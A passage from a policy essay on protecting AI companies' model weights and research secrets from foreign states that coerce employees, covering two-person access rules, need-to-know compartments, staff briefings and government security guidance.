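Some robbers chose other targets. *The Race Between Deterrence and Displacement* (Maheshri and Mastrobuoni, 2021) covers the timing and location of every bank robbery and security guard hiring in Italy over a decade. A guard cut a bank's chance of being robbed by 35% to 40%, but more robberies of nearby banks without guards offset over half of that reduction. Grandjean (1990) also found that some robbers in Switzerland shifted from better to less protected banks, though few shifted from banks to post offices. After bus companies introduced exact fares and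 on-board safes, robberies of New York bus drivers almost stopped, while subway robberies may have risen slightly.

Displacement is not inevitable. Clarke, Field and McGrath (1991), in *Target Hardening of Banks in Australia and Displacement of Robberies*, found little sign that the fall in bank robberies in Victoria after 1987 led to more robberies of other businesses or of banks in other states. But they doubted that better security had caused the fall, which was sudden and followed the arrest of some very active robbers. If security didn't cause it, the study is weak evidence about whether better security moves robberies elsewhere.

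The comparison with spying is also imperfect, because a time-delay safe works on robbers who are in a hurry, and a state can wait for months. The closest criminal parallel is the tiger kidnapping, in which a gang holds an employee's family hostage to make the employee hand over the employer's cash. IFSEC Global, a security trade publication, described these gangs as career criminals who, unlike most robbers, plan elaborately. It reported a forecast by the consultancy Control Risks that the gangs would spread to businesses with weaker security, such as food shops. Pharmacy statistics can show that ordinary robbers respond to advertised limits, but they are much weaker evidence about how patient, well-resourced coercers would respond.

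### What to publish

The company can briefly state that no employee, including executives and administrators, can copy model weights alone or authorise anyone else to do so alone. It can add that software chooses the second approver and records every request. If the company blocks access from abroad, it should say so too, because staff are easiest to threaten when they visit their home countries.

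States need to see the statement before they pick a target. Ontario requires pharmacies to post a sign at every public entrance and near the dispensary, and tells them to consider which language suits their community. An AI company could put its statement on its careers page and in staff profiles, in the languages that foreign officials read. Researchers should also be free to repeat it to strangers at conferences and to relatives, who may have to explain it to the police.

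### How to make it believable

Schelling advised making the claim true, since the truth is easier to prove. He gave the example of a person who shows accounts that a reputable firm has audited. An outside auditor could likewise try to obtain weights using one employee's permissions, then publish whether it succeeded.

AI companies don't yet have an agreed way to tell outsiders that no individual can hand over the weights. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked developing protocols for auditing AI companies seventh in importance among the field's priorities. Several members of Gekker's team work for Irregular, which sells such audits, and they disclose the conflict of interest. A foreign intelligence service may also discount a report that the AI company paid for, so the auditor needs a reputation that a false report would damage.

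A published standard makes the claim's meaning clear. Ontario requires all of its roughly 4,900 community pharmacies to have a solid metal safe with an opening delay of at least five minutes and no override code or key, so robbers can expect one at any pharmacy. Inspectors may arrive unannounced. The draft SL5 standard could play a similar role for AI companies once auditors can test against it.

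Daily practice matters as much as the equipment. *Bank Robbery and Technology*, Buechler and Leineweber's study of West German banks, concluded that employees' behaviour is more important than the mere presence of physical security. A detective told the Alberta College of Pharmacy that he had visited pharmacies where the safe door was open, at which point "it's not a safe anymore—it's a cupboard". If a chief executive gets a file without approval even once, staff will talk, and a state with a source inside the company will hear about it.

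On the public evidence, no leading AI developer could honestly tell outsiders today that no individual can hand over its weights. Anthropic could advertise its second-approver rule, but it doesn't claim to stop insiders with persistent access.

### What to keep back

American pharmacy chains advertise their time-delay safes but hide the details. Walgreens would not reveal how long its safes take to open, according to KFSN's *Walgreens installs time-delay safes to deter thieves* (2018). CVS announced its safes in Illinois but would not let CBS News show one. Ontario publishes the minimum delay, which is enough to discourage a robber, and lets each pharmacy set a longer one.

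An AI company can do the same by publishing the minimum number of approvers and keeping the actual arrangement private. It should not name approvers or key holders, because the names would help a state choose whom to threaten. It should share alarm thresholds, emergency procedures and known gaps only with auditors and regulators, in confidence.

### When the announcement doesn't work

A state may not believe that no individual can hand over the weights, and may threaten an employee and then harm them or a relative. Police in Edmonton have not linked time-delay safes in pharmacies to more violent robberies, and Grandjean found no increase in hostage taking at Swiss banks that had protected both their tellers and their staff entrances. But a robber has little reason to punish a pharmacist after leaving, while a state that threatens many emigrants may carry out one threat to show the others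 it is serious.

The best reply is to give employees a way to show that they were unable to comply, rather than that they refused. Punishing someone who tried and failed does less to deter others from refusing. Employees who have told the company about the threat could request access, which the company would deny, and pass the denial on to whoever is threatening them. Those who have told nobody can still point to the public statement that no individual can hand over the weights.

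Telling outsiders that no individual can hand over the weights won't always prevent harm. Suppose the announcement cuts the number of threats from ten to two, but raises the chance that each one ends in harm from 30% to 60%, because the victims can't protect themselves by complying. The expected number of people harmed falls from 3 to 1.2, but the two who still face threats are worse off than before. A company that makes its staff unable to comply therefore has a stronger duty to help their relatives.

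A state that believes the statement may coerce two employees instead. In the earlier example, the chance that both comply is 9%. If they can approve each other's requests, and complying then works half the time, the state expects to gain 45 units. Because either person might expose it, its expected loss rises to 32 units, but the threat is still worthwhile. If software picks the approver at random from four colleagues, the expected gain from one attempt drops to about 11 units, and the threat is no longer worthwhile. Schelling described a similar weakness in commitments that depend on a third party, since the adversary can bargain with that person. He noted that involving many people could make this too expensive.

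The statement should cover administrators, who are the obvious next target, and it is true only if the two-person rule binds them too. Keeping approvers' names private makes their relatives harder to find. These measures don't protect other companies, and the experience of the Italian banks suggests that a state may move on to a less protected developer. Ontario responded to a similar problem by requiring safes even in pharmacies that currently stock no narcotics. A common standard for AI would similarly have to include smaller developers, cloud providers and contractors that hold copies of the weights.

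The state can also ask for knowledge instead of weights. If an employee could describe a training method worth 100 units, and the description had an 80% chance of being useful, the state would expect to gain 24 units and lose 20 by making the threat, so the threat would just be worth making. A company therefore shouldn't suggest that its staff have nothing to give. It can limit how many people know each secret, but otherwise it depends on employees reporting the pressure. Employees do have one advantage, similar to that of voters in a secret ballot, because the state can't easily tell whether they have left something out, whereas it can test stolen weights by running them.

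Finally, the claim may be untrue. By April 2024 every community pharmacy in Ontario had reported using a time-delay safe. The Ontario College of Pharmacists' *Practice Insight* reports that inspectors have since found pharmacies with no proper safe, narcotics left outside it, override codes in use and managers who had signed false declarations. In all three of Calgary's pharmacy robberies in the first nine months of 2023, staff had left the safe open. Ontario's policy still seems to have worked overall, as police in Peel, a region next to Toronto, reported that pharmacy robberies fell by 59% in 2023 and by a further 75% in 2024.

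A false claim is more dangerous for an AI company, because a state needs to find only one gap to get the weights. The claim might deter states for a while, but it could also lead the company's managers to ignore warning signs about an employee they believe can't do any damage. Unannounced tests, including requests from senior executives, would catch many gaps. A company should close those gaps before it announces anything, since withdrawing a public claim would alert every state that had read it to a possible weakness.

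## What researchers know and access controls cannot protect

Access controls can stop someone from taking a huge file of model weights, but researchers go home every evening with what they know. At 150 words a minute, a person can say 9,000 words in an hour, about the length of a research paper, and no network monitor records any of it.

### What a researcher can give away by talking

The most valuable things researchers know are usually algorithmic secrets, such as how a company mixes its training data, or a change to a model's design that lets it learn as much with half the computing power. Companies increasingly keep these to themselves for commercial reasons. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that companies probably neglect the security of these secrets even more than the security of model weights, and *AI Integrity* (2026) describes the field of securing them as significantly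 underdeveloped.

A list of failed experiments is also useful to a competitor, though a researcher under pressure may think it harmless. Suppose only one of 20 plausible ideas for improving training works, and each takes a week to test. A competitor who tests them in random order needs 10.5 weeks on average to find the one that works. Learning which idea works saves 9.5 weeks, and learning only that ten particular ideas fail saves five.

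A researcher may also know the company's plans, such as what it will train next and when it will release the model. Knowledge of security routines, such as which alerts nobody reads and which colleague approves requests without checking them, is more useful to a spy than to a competitor. A state can use it to plan a hack or, as with facts about colleagues, to choose its next targets.

### What takes longer to pass on

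Some knowledge can't be passed on in an hour's conversation. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* explains how the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can store and copy, from tacit knowledge, some of which may be impossible to write down.

The classic evidence comes from attempts to copy a laser. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a new kind of high-pressure gas laser. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and later at five in North America. He found nobody who had succeeded using written sources alone, although several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone from one. A Canadian scientist told him that a published article was "always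 enough to show that you've done it", but never enough for anyone else to do it.

The circuit diagram for the laser left out some details, such as how short one wire had to be. People working from the diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Those who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, Collins told Physics Today (*Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*). Visiting a lab with a working laser was often not enough either, because the hosts did not fully understand why their own lasers worked. In a later case, Western physicists spent years trying to repeat Russian measurements of sapphire. Collins (2001) stresses the importance of personal contact and trust in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*.

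Nuclear weapons are a closer parallel to a state stealing from a rival. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, at first thought designing the bomb would be the easy part. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in The Independent in 1995 that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to bother joining the design laboratory at Los Alamos, which ended up needing several thousand staff. In a fuller study that year, they argued that if weapons design stopped for long enough, later designers would have to reinvent part of the craft.

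Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed account of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the Soviets tested a close copy in 1949. The four-year gap is weak evidence that tacit knowledge is important, because the Soviets also had to produce the plutonium. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that spying most likely sped up the Soviet programme. Most of the spies acted out of ideology, so their case is better evidence of what willing insiders can convey than of what coerced ones would.

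### How far this carries over to AI

AI research is easier to copy than a laser in one important way, because software does much the same thing on any similar machine. A stolen training script already contains details that a laser builder had to see for himself. Researchers who hand work to AI agents also have to write down instructions they might once have left unsaid, and the agents' logs preserve them. A state that gets documents like the 2,000 pages Linwei Ding took from Google needs less contact with the researcher than one that relies on conversation alone. It is harder to hand over judgement, such as knowing which idea deserves an expensive training run or whether a run that has started to go wrong will recover.

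How much a state can learn from a researcher also depends on the expertise it already has. Collins found that this partly determined how many visits a laboratory needed. Leading Chinese developers train models only months behind the best American ones, so a few sentences about a new method may be enough. A state with little AI industry would probably learn less from an hour with a frightened researcher and would do better to hire a team. In either case, the state needs computing power to use what it learns, as the Soviets needed plutonium.

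The scientists Collins studied also protected their secrets by answering questions but volunteering nothing, since a visitor often didn't know what to ask. One said he told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". A coerced researcher could try this, but it would work much less well against a questioner who trains large models or can compare two employees' answers.

### How fast secrets lose value

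A secret is worth less once competitors have matched it or found something better. The lag between closed models and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, gives one estimate of how fast that happens. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the lag was 93 days for the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 177 days for the best American one, Amazon's Ergo. Earlier flagship open models were roughly two to six months behind at launch.

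Other measures mostly give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average of four months since January 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, measured by the length of task a model can complete. Barry puts the lag on cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 benchmarks, gives four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide to ability.

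As a rough assumption, a secret loses half its value with each lag that passes. After a year, it would then keep 6% of its value with a three-month lag and 40% with a nine-month lag.

These figures probably understate how long a secret lasts. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A researcher may know a method months before the public sees a model that uses it, and a state that learned the method when the researcher did would gain those months as well. Competitors can also match a score without discovering the method behind it. The lag may be short partly because secrets already leak, in which case better protection would lengthen it.

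A secret's value also depends on how much computing it saves. Suppose better training methods cut the computing needed for the same result to a third each year, a common estimate for the decade to 2023. A secret that halves the computing is then worth about eight months of ordinary progress, and one that saves a fifth is worth about two and a half months. If the computing needed now falls tenfold a year, these figures drop to under four months and about five weeks. But small savings multiply, so ten separate methods that each save a fifth together cut the computing about ninefold. That is worth two years of progress at the slower rate and nearly one year at the faster.

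### Which secrets to guard

A company should therefore worry more about someone who knows the whole training recipe than about someone who knows one trick. The recipe for training data deserves particular care, because competitors can't get it from a published model. None of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla checked included a training data recipe.

| What the researcher knows | Can they pass it on in an hour? | How long it stays useful | What the company can do after a leak |
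|---|---|---|---|
| One new training method | Mostly, to an expert | Months | Little, except move on |
| The whole recipe, including data | In outline only | A year or more | Little |
| Failed experiments | Yes, as a list | Months | Little |
| Release plans | Yes | Until the announcement | Change the plans |
| Security routines | Yes | Until the company changes them | Change them |
| Colleagues' relatives, debts and visas | Yes | Years | Warn and help the colleagues |
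| Skill at running large training jobs | No | Probably years | Little |

Facts about colleagues stay sensitive for longer than a training method, though they seem trivial by comparison. If they leak, the company can't change them as it could a password. Few people should have access to records of employees' relatives abroad, visa problems or emergency loans, because together these records identify people a state could threaten.

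Because technical secrets soon go out of date, a state that coerces a researcher has to keep coming back for more. Each meeting gives the researcher another chance to report the coercion and the authorities another chance to notice it.

### Need-to-know groups

Organizations usually limit what one person can reveal by dividing research into need-to-know groups. Each project has a list of members and its own code, documents and chat channels. The project's leader proposes members, someone outside the group approves them, and membership ends when the work ends.

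If each employee has an independent 1% risk of being coerced each year, as assumed earlier, and 200 researchers know every secret, the chance that a state coerces at least one of them in a year is 87%. If only 20 know a particular secret, the chance for that secret is 18%. With ten such groups, the company still has an 87% chance of losing something, but the loss is usually one or two projects' secrets instead of all of them.

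Access groups should expire. If a method loses most of its value within a year, guarding it for five years mostly inconveniences the company's own staff. The company can open a project's documents to all its researchers some months after releasing the model, and restrict the data recipe and the methods behind the largest savings for longer.

Gekker and colleagues suggest that government security clearances, or something like them, could help AI companies to compartmentalise. But clearances require citizenship, so this would bring back the nationality bar. A company can instead choose each project's members by what the project needs. It should also record every refusal and have someone outside the project review the refusals for patterns, since a nervous manager could leave out everyone born in China without any written rule.

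### Separate rooms and buildings

Restricting who can open each file is not much use if people discuss the contents at lunch. Constantin, summarising a Financial Times report of November 2026, writes that OpenAI closes off parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles. It puts private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. Meta houses its Superintelligence Lab in a building in Menlo Park that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

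The Financial Times relied on a person familiar with each company's plans, and there is no public evidence of how well the arrangements work. But they apply to everyone outside the project, regardless of nationality or rank.

### The recording device at OpenAI

Meeting rooms need protection too, because people discuss things there that the company keeps out of shared files. In the case against the former OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive conference room, staff found the recorder on 30 September 2026, according to the criminal complaint. It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of the television. OpenAI concluded that it had been installed about two days earlier. Executives used the room to discuss proprietary research, product plans and dealings with governments.

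Prosecutors allege that the engineer, who worked on the product team until OpenAI fired him, had no authority to enter the room and that cameras filmed him there. The complaint also alleges that he had used a productivity tool to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and where executives sat (Kanchwala, 2026, *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*).

He has pleaded not guilty to the only charge, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors have not charged him with acting for a foreign government or stealing trade secrets. They have not explained what he meant to do with the recordings, and hundreds of audio files from his computer are still under investigation. IANS reports that his lawyer wrote in a court filing that prosecutors had acknowledged finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or acted as an unregistered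 Saudi agent.

Much of the court argument has been about whether he would flee. He is a Saudi citizen, and prosecutors say a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit him to an AI venture, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026). They also say a Saudi military official booked his wife and son's flight out of the country after his arrest. His lawyers reply that the family had planned to spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia and had bought tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation. They say the official is his wife's brother-in-law, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). A court released him on a $1 million bond in November. Prosecutors have asked it to return him to custody, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026).

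None of these accounts suggests that anyone threatened him, so the case is not evidence of coercion. It is also a poor argument for screening by nationality, because he had lived in the United States for 15 years and been a permanent resident since 2020. American export rules on sharing technology with foreigners generally treat permanent residents like citizens.

If the allegations are true, they show that a rule about who may enter a room needs a lock to enforce it. Companies can also keep phones out of sensitive rooms and search those rooms for devices.

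### Rules for writing, travel and leaving

Internal search tools and AI assistants can undo compartments if they read every document and answer anyone. They should return only what the person asking could already open. Calendars and staff directories need similar care, since a meeting's title and guest list can reveal a project whose documents are restricted. Staff need simple rules, such as discussing a closed project only in its own rooms and channels, because people forget complicated ones.

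A company can keep its laptops and logins out of a country, but a traveller still brings everything they remember. The company can offer briefings before travel and schedule optional work trips for after a model's release, when the traveller knows fewer secrets. Forbidding family visits would be harsh and would probably lead people to hide them. IANS reports that some technology companies have discussed not sending single male employees to conferences abroad, to avoid honey traps. That would bar people from conference travel by sex and marital status, and it would do nothing for a married woman whose parents live under the government doing the coercing.

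Employees who leave are harder to deal with. Non-disclosure agreements and trade-secret law may cover specific information, but, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out, they don't stop people from taking general skill and insight to their next job. California, where many AI companies are based, also voids most noncompete agreements. A company can move someone who gives notice onto less sensitive work and pay them to stay for a few months. On the rough assumption above, three months away from a secret halves its value if the lag is three months, but reduces it by only a fifth if the lag is nine months. A former employee can still be a target, so the company should keep taking their reports of threats.

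### What compartments cost

Secrecy slows research, though nobody seems to have measured by how much at an AI company. Collins describes a British laboratory that couldn't make its laser's electrodes and lost perhaps six months and £2,000 because it didn't know that another British laboratory had shaped them roughly with a file. An American laboratory had used aluminium banister rail. The British laboratories competed and shared little, much as closed project groups might. But openness took time too. One of the laser's inventors said that requests for talks and lectures had stopped his development work for a year.

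*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that the strictest security levels would severely affect recruitment, retention and research speed, and that companies won't adopt them unless governments require their competitors to. That forecast covers whole security programmes, and compartments are only one part of them. But if secrets lose half their value in three months, a company that delays its own research by months to protect them may end up worse off than if it had let some leak. Compartments therefore make most sense for a small number of large secrets.

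Closed groups also make it harder for colleagues to notice danger, because researchers can't object to experiments they can't see. *AI Integrity* gives the example of companies' methods for filtering harmful material out of training data. Keeping these methods secret makes it harder for an attacker to craft data that gets through, but it also concentrates power in the few people who know how the filter works. If a state coerces one of them into sabotage instead of theft, there are fewer colleagues who could catch it.

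A company can reduce this problem by giving a few safety reviewers access to closed projects, with each reviewer covering only some of them. Reviewers would be attractive targets for coercion, so they should be able to read a project's work but not copy it in bulk, and each project should have at least two reviewers. Confidentiality rules should also explicitly allow staff to raise safety concerns with these reviewers and with regulators without asking the project's leader.

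## Staff briefings and government guidance

Access controls can't protect what researchers know, so a company has to prepare them to recognise and report pressure from a foreign state, which it can do with defensive briefings.

### Who gets a briefing, and when

The company can take its list of people to brief from the role audit, which identifies everyone whose job would let them steal or damage something important. The list should also include members of closed research projects and executives' assistants, who know where their bosses will be and whom they will meet.

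| Occasion | Who attends | What the briefing adds |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | Everyone with the relevant access, including contractors | The full briefing, in person |
| Promotion or new access | The person who is moving | What a state would now want from them |
| Before travel | Anyone going to a country on the company's list | Border searches, exit bans, whom to ring |
| After a warning | The team, or everyone going to the event concerned | What the approach looked like, without naming the colleague who reported it |
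| Every year | Everyone with the relevant access | New cases, and practice in making a report |

The travel briefing depends on the destination, so an engineer born in Ohio and a colleague who grew up in Shanghai get the same one before a conference in Shanghai. The company should offer the briefing for private trips but not require it, since people who dislike being questioned about family visits may stop mentioning them.

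Executives need an extra safeguard. Former FBI operative Eric O'Neill warned that by the time security staff raise concerns about a relationship, an executive may be too emotionally invested in it to listen. Ma reports that he recommended giving others a way to intervene. One way is to let the head of security go straight to a named board member.

### What the briefing covers

A briefing should start with what a state could want from that particular person, because many staff assume they are too junior to interest anyone. It should then describe approaches, preferably from real cases. Most begin in a friendly way, like the one at the New York gym, but some people never meet the person watching them. Durns (2026), in *The Cold War has come to Silicon Valley*, describes the allegations against the Russian charged with stalking Palantir staff. US prosecutors also accuse him of acting as an unregistered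 foreign agent. He allegedly followed employees home, trailed one woman for nearly 30 miles, and tried to photograph laptop screens in coffee shops near the company. The FBI recovered a notebook with ten employees' addresses and an assessment of their strengths and weaknesses.

The practical lessons from the case are that staff should keep work off their screens in cafés, and should tell the company as well as the police if someone follows them. The suspect changed his car and phone number after a police report, so a company that hears from several employees may see a pattern that isn't clear from one police report.

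*Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) reports that the suspected hackers who impersonated Lynne Parker also posed as an Anthropic employee. Anyone who gets an unexpected online request from a colleague or an official should check it through a phone number or address they already had.

Threats to employees' families deserve as much briefing time as direct approaches to employees, and they may not sound like threats. An employee's mother might call to say that two polite officials came to tea, asked where her daughter works and hoped she would help an old classmate with his research. A brother's passport application might stall, and then someone might suggest a way to speed it up. Relatives may beg the employee to cooperate, or to tell nobody. The briefer should tell staff that all of this is worth reporting, even if no one has demanded anything yet.

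The instructions have to be short enough to remember while frightened:

1. Play for time. Say that the material is out of reach without other people's approval, which should be true, and avoid both agreeing and arguing.
2. Hand over nothing, even an organisation chart, because the state can use each delivery as blackmail.
3. Save the messages, and write down names, times and exact words the same day.
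4. Don't discuss the report with relatives on the phone or app that the threat came through, since the state may be listening.
5. Contact the named person on the security team, or the alternative outside it. If anyone nearby is in immediate danger, call the police first.
6. Report even if something has already gone to the other side.

The briefer then has to explain what happens after a report, including who will hear about it and what the company can't do. For example, it can't protect an employee's mother abroad from the police there, and a briefer who implies otherwise will lose the trust of the staff who know that country best. Staff should also practise making a report during the session, even if they only send a test message to the right person.

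### Briefing by access or by origin

A company could save time by briefing only staff from the countries it worries about most. Employees with parents in Iran or China face a danger that most of their colleagues don't, and a general session may seem a waste of time for everyone else.

Briefing only staff from countries of concern can miss most state approaches, even if those staff are approached more often. Suppose 1,000 people have sensitive access, 200 of them from countries of concern, and a state approaches 9% of that group each year and 3% of the rest. At these invented rates, there would be 18 approaches inside the group and 24 outside it, so briefing the group alone would miss 57% of all approaches.

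A separate session, like a nationality bar, could also make staff in that group less willing to report threats. A foreign intelligence service could use the attendance list to identify the staff most likely to have relatives it could threaten.

It is better to brief all staff on threats against family members and let anyone book a private follow-up about a particular country without saying why. The briefing also helps staff without relatives abroad, because a colleague may confide in them first.

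### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google told staff in 2026

The publicly reported advice is mostly about strangers and seduction. IANS reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all issued guidance to staff in 2026, ranging from avoiding strangers at industry events to not drinking alone in hotel bars. OpenAI warned employees that spies might target them through sexual advances, according to dpa-AFX's *Presse* (2026), which summarises a newspaper report.

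The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Wall Street Journal, describes OpenAI briefings that used old cases of Russian intelligence trying to recruit American diplomats. In one case, Russian intelligence sent women with champagne to diplomats' hotel rooms, then tried both female and male agents to see what would work. The article also reports that leading AI companies require staff to use privacy screens on public transport and to wipe whiteboards so that cleaners can't read them.

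This advice applies to all staff, so it excludes no one, unlike the idea of keeping single men away from foreign conferences. Some of it will be hard to follow, though, because researchers go to conferences to meet strangers, and they will soon stop taking seriously a rule they break every time they attend. It would be more realistic to let them talk to anyone and ask them to report warning signs, such as a new acquaintance who wants the friendship kept secret.

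None of these press accounts mentions advice about threats to relatives. The companies may cover it in sessions that haven't been reported. If they don't, an employee briefed on honey traps could still not know what to do if the police visit her parents.

Staff also judge a briefing by how the company treats the concerns they already raise. Five people told Reuters that OpenAI employees had complained to leaders and the board about weak security since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Some concluded that managers cared more about keeping pace with competitors, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security, and one source said the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers onto security infrastructure in August. A company that asks staff to report odd encounters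 should be able to show what it changed after earlier warnings.

### Whether training changes behaviour

No published trial seems to have tested whether briefings protect people against coercion. Phishing, in which an attacker uses a fake message to steal passwords or install malware, is much easier to study because researchers can send harmless fake messages and count the clicks.

The largest trials of phishing training are discouraging. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, ran ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months on more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organisation. They randomly assigned employees to different kinds of training or to none, and delivered the training when someone fell for a simulated attack. Training cut the failure rate by less than two percentage points. Employees who had recently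 completed the annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before. Most people spent very little time on the training material.

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. Training shown to employees after they clicked on a simulated phishing email didn't make them more resilient, and may have made some of them more likely to click again. But employees who were given a button for reporting suspicious emails identified new phishing campaigns quickly and kept using it throughout the study.

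A smaller experiment more closely resembled the approaches that worry AI companies. Bullée, Montoya and colleagues (2015), in *The Persuasion and Security Awareness Experiment*, sent people to the offices of 118 employees to ask for their keys. Of the employees who had been warned about such tricks, 37% handed over their keys, compared with 62.5% of the others. The effect may not last. In a telephone version with only 48 employees, published in 2016, 46% of those without a warning followed a caller's instructions to download software, compared with 9% of those warned a week earlier and 55% of those warned two weeks earlier. These percentages are very rough because so few people took part, but they are a reason to brief staff just before they travel as well as once a year.

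Results from phishing training probably understate how much a briefing can help staff respond to threats. An employee deals with an email in seconds, whereas a state's approach to a researcher may take weeks, which leaves time to ask for advice. Someone whose family is threatened will notice without training but needs to know whom to tell and what will happen next, which is easier to teach than how to spot a good forgery. Fear is the larger obstacle to reporting, and phishing trials reveal little about it.

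The result from the reporting button is the most useful, because a company doesn't need every employee to report an approach. Suppose a state approaches five employees, and each has a 20% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 67%, and it rises to 92% if briefings raise each person's chance to 40%. Real employees don't decide independently, and a state may approach only one, but the calculation is still a good reason to judge a briefing by how many people report approaches.

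A company can measure how well its briefings work by having testers pose as pushy recruiters or conference acquaintances, after telling staff that such tests happen. It should never simulate a threat to someone's family, because that would be cruel and would make staff wonder whether a real threat was a test.

### Britain's Secure Innovation guidance

Small companies rarely have former intelligence officers on staff to write their briefings, and Britain has published guidance for them since 2021. The first version of Secure Innovation came from the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), an arm of MI5, and the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. In 2023 the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) replaced CPNI and took over the guidance.

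In October 2023 the heads of the domestic security services of the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States, held a summit on protecting technology companies. A year later all five countries launched versions of guidance called *Secure Innovation*. The American version, from the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, is now on an archived government website that is no longer updated.

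The British booklet, the National Protective Security Authority's *Secure Innovation*, is for founders of start-ups. It is voluntary and mostly recommends cheap measures, such as making one board member responsible for security, listing the company's most valuable assets and restricting access to them. The NPSA recommends security training for the whole team from induction, with more support for people in higher-risk roles. It says reporting should be easy and routine, and managers should handle concerns without blame and tell those involved the outcome. It suggests responding supportively to uncharacteristic behaviour, such as a drop in performance, which would suit a frightened employee well.

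The NPSA's list of possible checks on applicants includes nationality and immigration status, but no guidance on how companies should use this information. The NPSA bases the depth of screening on the role, as a programme that doesn't bar nationalities would.

The booklet briefly advises companies to consider whether a trip adds risk, reduce that risk, and understand how local laws could expose their data. The American centre makes much the same points and offers separate travel guidance and downloadable scenarios.

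The booklet almost entirely omits coercion of staff, and none of its five case studies involves a threat to an employee. In one, criminals offered a Tesla employee money to install malicious software, and the plan failed because he reported it. The booklet mentions states that repress their own people only as buyers or thieves of technology whose conduct could damage a company's reputation.

The American version comes closer to addressing coercion. It explains that China's National Intelligence Law lets intelligence agencies compel individuals and organisations to cooperate, with no right to refuse. But this appears in the advice on expanding into foreign markets, where a founder will probably read it as a warning about data storage, although the law also applies to employees' relatives in China. The American list of signs of a risky insider, which includes debt, unexplained wealth and aggression,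 describes a disgruntled employee. It could miss a coerced employee, who may be loyal, solvent and terrified.

Neither version includes an evaluation, and the 2024 launch announcement gives no figure for how many companies had used the British guidance by then. An AI start-up can adopt the advice on access, training and blame-free reporting unchanged, and add its own page on threats against relatives.

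### What the US government offers

American defence contractors with security clearances must already train staff and file suspicious contact reports as part of a government counterintelligence system. According to IANS, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency received more than 22,000 of these reports in its latest annual count, down from about 32,000. It received about eight reports for each incident it identified, so a company that teaches staff to report should expect most reports to be harmless and tell staff that this is normal.

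AI companies without clearances are outside that system, but President Trump offered them something similar on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He gave the defence and energy departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" AI companies. These may include threat intelligence, help with vetting staff, joint security exercises and technical support like that given to defence contractors.

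Threat intelligence could be very useful against coercion. If an agency learns that a foreign service is collecting the names of a company's engineers, the company can brief those engineers before anyone approaches them. But the memorandum's section on partnerships doesn't mention threats to staff, help for relatives, or the FBI, which investigates such threats inside the United States. Companies can't demand any of this help, because the memorandum creates no enforceable rights and depends on funding.

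The memorandum may also make some companies wary. Trump told agencies to end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though agencies can grant exceptions for purposes such as sharing threat intelligence. A company in dispute with the administration may hesitate to tell it which employees have vulnerable families.

The 120 days ended on 3 October. IANS's December account of foreign spying on AI companies mentions the order but no resulting partnership. Agencies might keep such partnerships confidential, so the omission is weak evidence that none exists.

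On 5 November the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force, partly to counter misuse of AI by foreign states. The name follows an order from Trump that federal agencies use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Goudsward, 2026, *US Justice Dept tells staff to call AI 'super intelligence'*). The task force coordinates criminal and civil enforcement and is the department's main link to a similar White House group (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

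Its early output concerns how companies behave. On 3 December the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance that prosecutors will use to judge compliance programmes at businesses that develop or use AI. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the nine-page memo calls for rigorous internal controls that detect and fix problems quickly, and that the department stresses it won't be a "general regulator" of AI. The guidance may encourage better access controls, but it doesn't help an engineer whose father has just been fired to put pressure on the family.

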